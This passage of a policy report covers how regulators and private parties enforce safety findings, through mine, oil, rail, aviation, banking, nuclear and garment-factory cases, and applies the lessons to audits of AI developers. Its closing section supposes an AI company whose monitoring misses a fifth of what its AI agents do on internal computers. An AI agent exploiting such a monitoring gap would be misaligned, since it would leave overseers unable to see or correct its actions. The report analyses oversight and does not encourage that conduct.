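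Daily fines are hard on a company that disputes a finding in good faith, because the total grows during the dispute. They can also push a company into a quick, superficial fix to end the fines. Both problems are worse in AI, where evaluators often lack agreed tests for whether a safeguard works.

Disgorgement makes a firm give up what it gained from a violation, so the penalty grows with the gain. Because some violators escape punishment, disgorgement needs an extra penalty, as in the FTC's 2012 case against Google.

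The gain can also be hard to calculate. Chopra believed that Facebook's violations had helped it attract app developers and strengthen its advertising business, but it would be hard to separate that benefit from the rest of the company's growth. An AI developer that loses money overall may argue that it has no profit to give up. Courts can limit the remedy as well. Chopra listed forfeiture of gains among the FTC's usual powers in 2019, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the section of the law he cited did not allow the agency to recover money.

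### Penalties for executives

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the managers who chose to break the rule may already have collected their bonuses. Personal liability penalises the people who make the decisions. Under the 2019 Facebook order, Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy programme, and a false certificate exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings.

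In 2020 a regulator punished John Stumpf, the former chief executive of the American bank Wells Fargo, for past conduct. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking.

One objection from economic theory is that fining the manager instead of the company makes no difference, because a company that wants her to take a risk can pay her enough to cover the fine. This argument fails if the fine is more than she owns and the company cannot legally cover it, or if the penalty is prison or a ban from the industry, which no salary can fully make up for.

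A more practical objection is that certificates may reward ignorance. Zuckerberg has to certify only that he knows of no material violation, and Chopra doubted that this requirement would outweigh Zuckerberg's duty to shareholders. A chief executive in that position has a reason to ask an auditor fewer questions. Liability could also fall on the wrong person, such as a safety manager who signed the form but had no power to delay a release. Candidates might then refuse the job, and engineers might say less to outside evaluators. Punishing only executives who knew of a serious finding and left it uncorrected would reduce these risks, but would also give staff a reason to keep findings from executives.

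### Limits on growth and production

Some regulators can restrict how much a firm grows or produces until it fixes a fault. The cost to the firm rises with the value of what it cannot sell, so the regulator doesn't need to calculate the right fine. In the example of the early release, an order that kept the model off the market until the safeguard was ready would cancel the $270 million gain. Such an order also works on a firm that could never pay for the disaster, because the order takes effect before the harm occurs.

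In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management of risk. The cap lasted until June 2025. Over that period JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to about $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo stayed roughly the same size. The bank eventually made the changes the Federal Reserve wanted, but slowly. In 2021, more than three years into the cap, another regulator fined it $250 million for inadequate progress on compensating customers. Wells Fargo also paid several billion dollars in fines and changed its chief executive during those years, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the cap.

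The Federal Aviation Administration used a similar power over Boeing. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month. Boeing built fewer than that throughout 2024, partly because it slowed the line to fix defects and partly because its workers went on strike, so the limit held back little production at first. It mattered more in 2025, when Boeing was ready to build more and needed the agency's permission. In October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed Boeing's production lines, the agency raised the limit to 42 a month. Boeing had other reasons to improve, since airlines and passengers had also seen the accident. But the agency's fines would probably not have worked as well, because the $3.1 million it proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of violations was less than half an hour of Boeing's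 revenue.

Both limits also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Airlines waited longer for aircraft and suppliers lost orders. In 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily loosened Wells Fargo's cap so that the bank could lend to small firms during the pandemic. Regulators may hesitate to restrict a company that many people depend on, which makes the threat less credible. A cap that lets a firm continue at its current size avoids part of this problem, because the firm can keep serving its existing customers.

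A regulator could limit the number of customers for an AI developer's new model, the computing power the company uses for training, or the release of its next model. A cap on customers would not prevent dangerous experiments inside the company, and a cap on training could let a rival in another country move ahead. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, once it has published them. Any of these limits would need a clear condition for lifting it. The FAA could count defects on a production line, but evaluators have no comparable measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

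## What happens when regulators find violations and do not act?

The power to shut a firm down deters only if firms expect the regulator to use it. In 1977 Congress gave American mine regulators the power to order miners out of part of a mine that had shown a pattern of serious violations, each time they found another one there. Thirty-two years later, regulators had never successfully used this power, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010).

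### Why regulators hold back

Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, describe the burdens of fining a firm, which include staff time, negotiations, court costs, appeals, and pressure from industry groups and politicians to be lenient. They infer that these burdens are large from the fact that regulators usually set fines far below the legal maximum, even though firms respond to higher ones.

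Firms can make penalties harder to enforce by contesting them. American coal companies did so after the government increased mine safety penalties in 2007, according to MSHA (2012), the Mine Safety and Health Administration's review of its own enforcement. The penalties it proposed for coal mines grew from about $30 million in 2006 to more than $108 million in 2010, and the share of that money that companies contested rose from 46 to 71 percent. The number of contested violations waiting for a ruling grew from 2,181 in January 2006 to 58,157 in April 2010, and the agency did not have the staff to deal with them. Much of the increase in penalties had therefore not taken effect.

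A regulator may also depend on the firm's knowledge, and officials who need a company's engineers to explain a design are poorly placed to tell those engineers they are wrong. Closing a mine or factory also puts blameless workers out of a job, and their elected representatives will complain. Other officials sincerely expect cooperation to achieve more, as Ayres and Braithwaite do for a first violation. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because officials rarely write down why they did nothing.

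### Upper Big Branch, 2010

On 5 April 2010, methane ignited at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia and set off a coal dust explosion that killed 29 miners. Performance Coal, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, ran the mine.

In the 18 months before the explosion, inspectors cited 684 violations at the mine. In the last six of those months, its rate of "unwarrantable failures", which involve worse than ordinary negligence, was more than nine times the average for other mines of its type.

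MSHA could order miners out of a dangerous area, propose a fine of up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, investigate managers personally, refer cases for prosecution, and issue a pattern-of-violations notice. If inspectors found a serious violation within 90 days of such a notice, MSHA would order miners out of the affected part of the mine. It would do the same for each further serious violation until an inspection of the whole mine found none.

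MSHA used its milder sanctions heavily. It proposed more than $1.3 million in fines over the 18 months, and in 2009 it issued 48 orders that kept miners out of an area until the company fixed the fault. According to MSHA's review, the inspectors forced the company to correct hundreds of hazards.

The agency did not use the sanctions that the company had most reason to fear. Eight violations met the criteria for review as flagrant, but the district office sent none of them to headquarters. In six cases, inspectors and their supervisors recommended investigating the managers, but the district never opened a full investigation. In one of the six, loose coal lay up to two feet deep in several tunnels, and an inspector measured almost 3 percent methane nearby. The district's head of investigations wrote that this "did not pose a high degree of risk".

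MSHA's reviewers disagreed with him and blamed a lack of staff. The law required four complete inspections of every underground mine each year, and the district met that quota partly by assigning its investigators to inspections, which left fewer people to act on what the inspections found.

The agency took nearly 13 years to write the rules for its pattern-of-violations power. Safety+Health's *MSHA's pattern-of-violations program not working* explains that the rules counted a violation only after the company had exhausted its appeals, so contesting a citation also delayed the use of the power. ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk* adds that a company could gain time by submitting a plan for improvement, even a weak one. The agency also limited at times how many mines a district would monitor, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General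 was concerned that ten mines might have escaped attention as a result. The agency issued only one notice in those years, in 2008, and it failed after the company successfully challenged some of the citations behind it.

In December 2007 the agency warned the company that Upper Big Branch could receive a notice unless it cut its rate of serious violations by 30 percent in the first quarter of 2008. The company cut the rate by 51 percent, and the agency took no further action. The threat seems to have worked, although the mine also produced 37 percent less coal in 2008 than in 2007. In 2009 production more than tripled, and citations and orders rose from 197 to 517, partly because inspectors spent more time there. The agency should have issued a second warning, but a software error left eight citations out of the calculation.

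The company paid the smaller penalties and contested the larger ones. Over the 18 months it paid $239,907 for 353 violations, or about $680 each. On the day of the explosion it was still contesting 366 violations worth nearly $1.2 million, or about $3,200 each, some dating from 2006. Managers also hid problems by warning foremen when inspectors arrived, recording hazards in internal production reports instead of the official books, and intimidating miners who might have spoken up. After the explosion, auditors found that the 2008 rate of lost-time injuries was 89 percent higher than the company had reported.

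MSHA concluded that the company had caused the explosion and found no evidence that its own staff had. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), a panel of four experts from outside the agency accepted this but thought it understated what enforcement could have done. The panel judged that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. Inspectors had visited one tunnel four times without citing the missing roof supports. The roof there later fell and blocked the air that should have cleared the methane. The company also could not have hidden the coal dust that spread the explosion. Much of the failure was therefore in detecting violations, which tougher penalties would not have fixed.

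After the explosion, MSHA imposed $10.8 million in penalties and cited 21 flagrant violations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*.

The agency had also ignored findings about its own work. The Independent Assessment Panel compared the review with five earlier ones, which followed mine accidents between 2001 and 2007. All five had found incomplete inspections and weak supervision, and four had found that the agency used its enforcement powers badly. Each had recommended better training and guidance, but the agency faced no penalty if the next review found the same faults.

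### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Two weeks after the mine explosion, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Inspectors from the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had visited the rig about once a month and recorded no violations on their last visit, on 1 April. But the agency had a more general warning from a study it commissioned in 2004, which found that few new rigs could be relied on to cut through their drill pipe in an emergency at their maximum working depth.

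MMS could order a rig to stop work or fine a company up to $35,000 a day for each violation. The well was costing BP roughly $1 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for a violation was less than the cost of an hour's drilling. Neither sanction helped at this well, because inspectors had found no violations to punish. The official who approved BP's drilling permit later testified that he had not checked for the required proof that the rig could cut its pipe.

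According to ARCUS, an Arctic research group, the presidential commission found that the spill was foreseeable and preventable. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission traced weak oversight partly to a conflict of interest, because MMS both regulated offshore wells and collected the government's income from them. The agency also lacked money, expertise and adequate rules. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* records that the interior secretary abolished MMS two months after the blowout.

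### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The train belonged to a small railway, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic. The engineer had set seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a regulator repeatedly finding a fault. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, had classed the railway as a higher risk for several years and inspected it more often. Its inspectors found problems with the track, training and how crews secured parked trains. The department could order the railway to stop an unsafe practice or prosecute it, but it could not impose fines without going to court until 2015.

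The department mostly relied on the railway to fix the problems inspectors found. The railway usually did so, but the same problems often reappeared at later inspections. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the department's Quebec office had not made sure the railway dealt with the causes. The office did not audit the railway's safety management system until 2010, eight years after the railway drew it up, and had no procedure for checking that the railway carried out its correction plans. Headquarters in Ottawa did not know how weak the Quebec office's oversight was.

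### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing had not told key officials how powerful the system had become, so the FAA could hardly have punished that fault before the first crash.

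The FAA knew that Boeing had trouble following its rules. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it missed improvement targets over the next five years. The FAA could also have taken back the certification work it had delegated to Boeing, or grounded an aircraft it thought unsafe. After the first 737 MAX crash, it issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

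Boeing did not meet all the terms of the 2015 settlement, and in 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalty. The sum was modest for Boeing, but the agency did carry out its threat.

In 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that the FAA's certification system was effective. But later that year the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient, and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The FAA has since limited 737 production, which suggests that a regulator can recover some of its willingness to act.

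### What disasters cannot show

Inquiries study the places where something went wrong. If regulators are just as lenient where nothing goes wrong, leniency alone cannot explain the disasters.

Regulators seem to have treated the Upper Big Branch coal mine much like mines that did not explode. In its district, at least 137 violations met the criteria for review as flagrant over 18 months. The district manager sent ten of them to headquarters, and one resulted in a flagrant penalty. At coal mines nationwide, at least 318 violations met the criteria, and headquarters pursued 33. Regulators did not use the full pattern-of-violations power against any mine until April 2011. The unusual danger at Upper Big Branch therefore came from something other than weak enforcement, probably the company and the gas in the coal.

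Leniency could still have made explosions more likely at every mine. Comparing mines cannot reveal this if the regulator was lenient with all of them. Investigators also know that an explosion followed, which makes a warning look more obvious to them than it did to an inspector with hundreds of other violations to follow up.

A better test would compare mines with similar records, some that the regulator acted against and some that it spared by accident. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found three logic errors in the software that screened mines for patterns of violations, so some mines may have escaped a warning for reasons unrelated to their safety. Researchers could check whether those mines later had more injuries than the mines that got a warning, though there may be too few such mines for a firm answer. MSHA reports that the mines it warned in 2010 later had considerably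 fewer violations and injuries, but it had picked them for their bad records, which tend to improve anyway, and every mine was under closer scrutiny after the explosion.

The inquiries are more useful for showing how leniency works. They found that some companies had learned to delay penalties, and that some officials treated a promise to fix a fault as if the fault had been fixed.

### Leniency that is part of the plan

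Regulators are sometimes lenient on purpose, saving harsh treatment for repeat violators, as in Harrington's model. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) estimated what regulators gain from this approach in air pollution enforcement, where the EPA labels the worst offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and larger fines.

A Texas oil refinery shows how the label works. In 2011 workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it paid double the fine for a minor release similar to earlier ones. The releases and fines continued until it made two investments in pollution control, and the regulator removed the label in 2013.

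Blundell and colleagues used more than 2.5 million quarterly records, covering almost every plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They inferred how burdensome each consequence was from when plants invested in cleaner equipment. On average, one quarter as a high priority violator was about as burdensome to a plant as a $10,900 fine, and an inspection was about as burdensome as an $8,200 fine. Inspections therefore carry a small penalty of their own, even if the inspector finds nothing. Investing in equipment was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine, so a plant would do it only to avoid a long run of smaller burdens.

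They then simulated a regulator that fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines. In this simulation, there were more than 22 times as many high-priority violators, and pollution damage was 267 percent higher. Keeping pollution at its current level without escalating fines would require total fines more than seven times as large. Making fines rise even more steeply for the worst offenders added little.

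These figures come from a model of how plants would respond, and no regulator has tried the alternative. The version published in 2020 put the extra pollution damage at 164 percent, so the exact size is uncertain, but it is large in both versions.

Shimshack and Ward's finding at first seems to conflict with this conclusion. In their water pollution data, a little more punishment prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that rarely break the rules.

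Preventing a violation can take more in penalties at a frequent violator than at an occasional one, even when the frequent violator responds more to the threat. In an invented example, one mill breaks its limit ten times a year and another does so once every five years. The regulator raises the expected penalty for a violation by $10,000 at both. The first mill then has one fewer violation every two years, and the second has one fewer every ten years. The first mill responds more, as frequent violators did in the real data, but the regulator must impose about $100,000 a year in extra penalties on it to keep the threat believable, compared with about $2,000 on the second. Each violation prevented therefore takes $200,000 in penalties at the first mill and $20,000 at the second.

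The two findings are compatible because Blundell and colleagues compared the present system with one that has no escalation, while Shimshack and Ward asked where additional enforcement effort should go. A regulator could be right to punish repeat offenders more and still escalate too far. Shimshack and Ward also counted every violation as equally bad, which is reasonable for mills that slightly exceed their permits but not for coal mines, where the worst offender may also be the one most likely to kill people.

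### How to tell when a threat has died

A regulator can be lenient and keep its threat credible if the firm knows what will happen when the fault returns and has seen it happen. The Texas refinery met both conditions because its next fine doubled. The 2007 warning to Upper Big Branch had a clear target and a deadline, but one good quarter was enough to satisfy the regulator, which had never imposed the threatened consequence on any mine. At Lac-Mégantic, the railway could satisfy inspectors by correcting the same fault each time it recurred.

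The table lists signs that firms may have stopped believing a regulator. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation | What to check for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same finding keeps returning | Train securement at the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic | The firm breaks the rule by accident and quickly corrects it | Whether successive audits of one developer report the same fault |
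| Firms contest penalties or leave them unpaid | Nearly $1.2 million in contested penalties at Upper Big Branch | The regulator's findings are often wrong | How many penalties developers contest, and how long rulings take |
| The regulator never uses its top sanction | The pattern-of-violations power, unused for 32 years | No firm has deserved it | How often the European Commission restricts or withdraws a model |
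| Deadlines slip | 45 of 49 extensions at Upper Big Branch were too long or had no documented reason | The repair is difficult | Whether officials set dates for repairs, and why they extend them |

Contested penalties would be the easiest to check, because lawsuits leave public records. But there may be very few, since California's suit against OpenAI is the only prominent state case over the control of frontier models. One long case would be little evidence of whether developers in general use appeals to delay penalties.

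Repeated findings will be harder to spot. Anyone could compare published Illinois audits from year to year, but a developer could redact a recurring fault, or a new auditor might describe it differently. California's anonymised account of safety incidents will help less, because outsiders will not be able to tell whether five similar incidents happened at five companies or one. California could solve this by giving each developer the same code every year, though readers might guess the names because there are so few developers.

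The Commission has not yet used its top sanction, withdrawing an AI model, but this means little so far because its power to fine providers is new and it may not have needed to withdraw one. It would mean more if evaluators had reported serious faults for several years, developers had not corrected them, and the Commission had still not acted. The same test cannot be applied to California's SB 53, which has no comparable sanction.

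It would also be worth counting the staff who handle findings after an audit. The mine regulator lost its investigators because it had to meet an inspection quota. Illinois avoids part of that problem by making developers pay for the audits, but the Attorney General's office will still have to read a report from every audit. If the number of reports grows and the number of lawyers does not, developers will be able to tell that a penalty has become less likely.

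## Do markets and peers punish firms when the law does not?

Customers, investors and rivals can punish a firm even when the regulator does not. Share prices are one measure of how much they do, because investors react to bad news within days and stand to lose money if they misjudge what it will cost the firm.

### Separating lost reputation from the fine

Shareholders bear a company's fine, so the total value of its shares should fall by about that much even if no one trusts the company less. Researchers therefore subtract the fine from the fall and treat the rest as the reputational loss, meaning what investors expect the company to lose as customers, lenders and suppliers offer it worse terms.

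Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties against British companies, mostly banks and other financial firms. They used about a year of trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the three days around the announcement of a penalty.

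Suppose a bank worth £20 billion normally rises and falls with the market. Over the three days, the market rises by 0.5 percent and the bank's shares fall by 1.5 percent. The bank has therefore lost 2 percent, or £400 million, relative to what investors would have expected. If the regulator ordered it to pay £50 million in fines and compensation, the estimated reputational loss is the remaining £350 million.

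The remainder can include other costs, such as lawsuits that investors expect or lost profits from a practice that the regulator has stopped. These problems are smaller in the British data. Between 2001 and early 2011, the regulators usually said nothing in public until they had finished a case, and then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholders there almost never sue. Armour and colleagues also tested whether lost profits from the banned practice could explain the fall, and concluded that they could not. Of 341 announcements, they kept only the 40 that concerned listed companies and had not leaked or coincided with other news.

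### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

In those 40 cases the shares fell by 1.68 percent on average, and the reputational loss was almost nine times the fine. But the whole loss came from the 26 cases in which the company harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14, which included failures to guard against money laundering, the shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percent, although the fines were slightly larger relative to company size.

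Larger American studies of fraud and pollution show the same split. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed all 585 firms that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The firms lost 38 percent of their market value on average as the news came out. On the average figures, a firm worth $1 billion would lose $380 million: about $93 million as investors corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, $33 million for expected legal penalties, and $253 million in lost reputation.

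Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that market losses from pollution and other environmental offences were about as large as the legal penalties, not a multiple of them. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the first press report of an allegation cut share values by 1.69 percent on average. The summary also reports that companies lost more when their eventual fines or damages were larger, but that the type of harm made no difference.

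| Misconduct | Who bore the harm | Cases | Average fall in share value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US, 1978–2002 | Investors | 585 | 38% | Over 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Breaches of UK financial rules, 2001–2011 | Customers or investors | 26 | 2.62% | About 7 times the fine and compensation |
| Breaches of UK financial rules, 2001–2011 | Outsiders | 14 | None | None detected |
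| Environmental violations, US, 1980–2000 | Mostly outsiders | 478 | 1.69% at the first report | Too small to distinguish from zero |

The simplest explanation is self-interest, since a saver has little reason to leave a bank for laundering someone else's money. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the British figures for harm to outsiders are consistent with a true loss of up to about 2 percent. But the difference between the two British groups was statistically significant, and it held when Armour and colleagues added back the less clean cases.

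The evidence so far points against Mirova's suggestion that social media and sustainable investing may have made pollution more damaging to a company's reputation since 2000. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and confirmed its result, then applied the method to newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational loss was again statistically insignificant. Customers may be even less able to punish a polluter when they cannot choose their supplier. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024), a working paper, found that violations left power companies' operating income unchanged, while consumers bore part of the cost through electricity prices.

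These studies are weaker evidence about what markets do when the law does nothing. Nearly every case involved an official charge or penalty, or the prospect of one, so investors could trust the finding without judging it themselves. In the pollution cases, share prices seem to have fallen mostly because investors expected legal costs. If an audit found a danger to outsiders that no authority could penalise, investors would have little reason to expect such costs.

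Armour and colleagues similarly argue in VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. For accounting fraud, Karpoff and colleagues show that private parties already impose the largest cost on firms, but they could study only firms that the authorities had caught.

### Nuclear plants that grade each other

Investors see only what becomes public, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American plant owners set up after the Three Mile Island accident, works in private. Its inspectors are highly intrusive. A nuclear consultant told E&E News (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that their reviews go well beyond those of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

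INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5 and does not publish it. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, describes an annual conference where chief executives learned how one another's plants had done, which was uncomfortable for those at the bottom. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

Executives care about a rival's bad grade partly because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant. The engineer and blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the owners insurers of one another, and that the industry realised it only after Three Mile Island. He has a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors and credits INPO's success to experienced plant operators who knew what to look for. If he is right, much of INPO's advantage comes from finding faults and explaining them,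 as the teaching view would predict.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of INPO's grades and criticism failing to change how an owner ran its plant. For several years, INPO had pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve the plant's management, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the president and the chief executive left early in 1988.

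The criticism mattered far more once the plant was earning nothing and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. In an unsigned comment on Devanney's site, a reader claims that INPO got a couple of chief executives dismissed by threatening their plants' certification, and so their insurance. This recollection is weak evidence, but if accurate, it would suggest that the insurance threat sometimes worked by itself.

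Plant owners also gain from INPO in ways that don't depend on threats. Jeff Place of INPO told E&E News that costs fall as plants help each other improve, and a plant that breaks down less sells more electricity. Because better safety and higher profits often went together, peer pressure works more easily in nuclear power than in an industry where safeguards only cost money.

Nobody has observed INPO operating without the NRC behind it, and the two remain close. The NRC's chair spoke at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO and the NRC also jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

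### Garment factories before and after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands are a clearer comparison, because they bought audits of their suppliers for years before they agreed to act on the findings. The audits began after sweatshop scandals in the 1990s. By 2011 Walmart alone was paying for more than 9,800 factory inspections a year, according to GBH's *Factory Audits and Safety Don't Always Go Hand in Hand* (2013). An investment analyst said in the same piece that companies were buying protection for their brands.

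On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, two of its factories had gone through the audit process of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an industry body, and no auditor had identified a safety risk. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited one factory a few months earlier and reported that the construction quality was good. The human rights organisation ECCHR has accused TÜV Rheinland of ignoring professional standards, though its *More for show than safety* acknowledges that nobody had asked the certifier to assess the structure.

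BSCI's managing director defended its auditors by saying that they were not building engineers and mostly found wage and safety violations, according to HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*. A garment worker told HuffPost that owners instructed workers what to say to auditors.

The day before Rana Plaza collapsed, an engineer saw cracks in the building and said that everyone should leave. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but the garment factories called their workers back the next morning. The audits had failed to find the fault. When the engineer found it, the factories still had orders to fill, and no buyer had promised to punish them for ignoring him.

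Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It changed several things at once, as Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020), an advocacy group, describes:

- Qualified engineers inspected each factory, set deadlines for repairs and came back to check them.
- Brands helped factories to afford the work, through higher prices, cheap loans or direct payments.
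- Brands had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make the repairs.

The Accord was also a contract that unions could enforce against the brands. Two international union federations brought two arbitration cases against brands under it, both seated in The Hague, according to the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021). Both ended in settlements, and in one the brand agreed to pay more than $2 million, mostly towards repairs.

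That clause matters because a brand that drops a cheap supplier loses money if its competitors keep buying there. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, 217 brands had made the same promise under the Accord. A factory that refused to make repairs would therefore lose most of its important European customers at once, and a brand that broke the promise could be taken to arbitration.

Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with sweeping change in building safety, which he attributes to its binding terms and the power it gave workers' representatives. He found this striking because brands were pressing suppliers for lower prices and faster delivery during the same period. The International Accord, which now runs the wider programme, reports 76,804 inspections and 297,126 safety findings in Bangladesh as of 30 September 2026. The 1,766 factories covered had completed an average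 of 81 percent of repairs by then. These are the programme's own figures, and some of the factories joined recently.

Researchers cannot say how much of the improvement came from the threat of losing buyers, because other things changed too. Engineers replaced auditors who knew little about buildings, brands put money into repairs, and factory owners had just seen Rana Plaza collapse. A rival programme also weakens the case that the contract itself was responsible. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions could not take the brands to arbitration, yet NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* found that both programmes had improved conditions in many factories. The Alliance's members also cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. The threat to factories may therefore matter more than whether unions can take the brands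 to arbitration, at least while the public is watching.

### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry tried a code of conduct with much weaker enforcement. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the public lost trust in chemical companies. According to Nash, trade associations adopt environmental codes mainly in industries that have lost public trust. The main American chemical association started Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to commit to better environmental, health and safety practices.

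King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

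Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes problems with industry self-regulation partly to each company's temptation to let the rest of the industry pay. A code that expels no one is also most attractive to companies with something to hide, because they benefit from the other members' good reputation.

Members and non-members may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that joining slowed any firm's progress. It also relied on self-reported emissions, so members would look worse than they were if Responsible Care made them report more honestly. The industry's spokesman, Terry Yosie, replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.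 By pointing to new checks, he partly conceded the criticism that checks had been missing.

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes have impartial checks on whether members comply, often by third parties, and either campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline those that do not.

### When firms keep promises to police themselves

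Some firms keep voluntary promises, and how regulators treat them affects which ones do. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance among American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

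This result gives the teaching view some support. A company that volunteers may be sincere, while one that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. But regulators are more likely to threaten plants with bad records, and Short and Toffel found that plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their promises. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

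In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short describes activists as another source of surveillance, and she thinks they could supply some of the attention that makes firms keep their word. Her study cannot show whether activists would do as well as regulators, because the regulators who watched the plants she studied could also fine them.

### What the successes had in common

INPO and the Bangladesh Accord both sent inspectors who understood the hazards they were looking for. Both could impose a loss that a firm could not easily avoid by going elsewhere, since a nuclear plant has few alternative insurers and a garment factory could not quickly replace most of its large buyers. The insurers and buyers had agreed beforehand to impose that loss. Companies in Responsible Care began with the same kind of shared reputation as nuclear operators, but a company that ignored the code stood to lose very little.

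Every success had state power or an enforceable contract behind it. INPO depends on the NRC's licences and on a federal law that makes owners pay for each other's accidents. The Accord needed much less from the Bangladeshi government, but brands had signed a contract that arbitrators could enforce. The Alliance comes closest to an exception because the companies ran it themselves, but it worked alongside the Accord, under intense public attention, and its members could withdraw their commercial contracts.

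Evidence from three regimes cannot rule out that private pressure sometimes works alone. Scholars study industries after a disaster or a scandal, and a supplier that quietly fixes a fault because one customer complained leaves no record. Such cases are probably most common where the fault would hurt the customer, as the share-price studies suggest. Where the fault endangers strangers, the best evidence that buyers can be made to act is the Accord, which they signed only after more than a thousand people had died.

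## Which consequences other than penalties can follow an AI audit finding?

Under the Bangladesh Accord, clothing brands agreed in advance to drop any factory that refused to make repairs. AI developers' customers, insurers and investors have no comparable agreement, so the consequences of a bad audit depend on who hears about it and how each responds.

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI company finds that the company's monitoring system misses a fifth of what its AI agents do on internal computers, although the company has told customers it monitors everything. Even without action by a regulator, the finding could cost the company money, but only if people outside the company learn of it.

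### Evaluators who publish, refuse to endorse or leave

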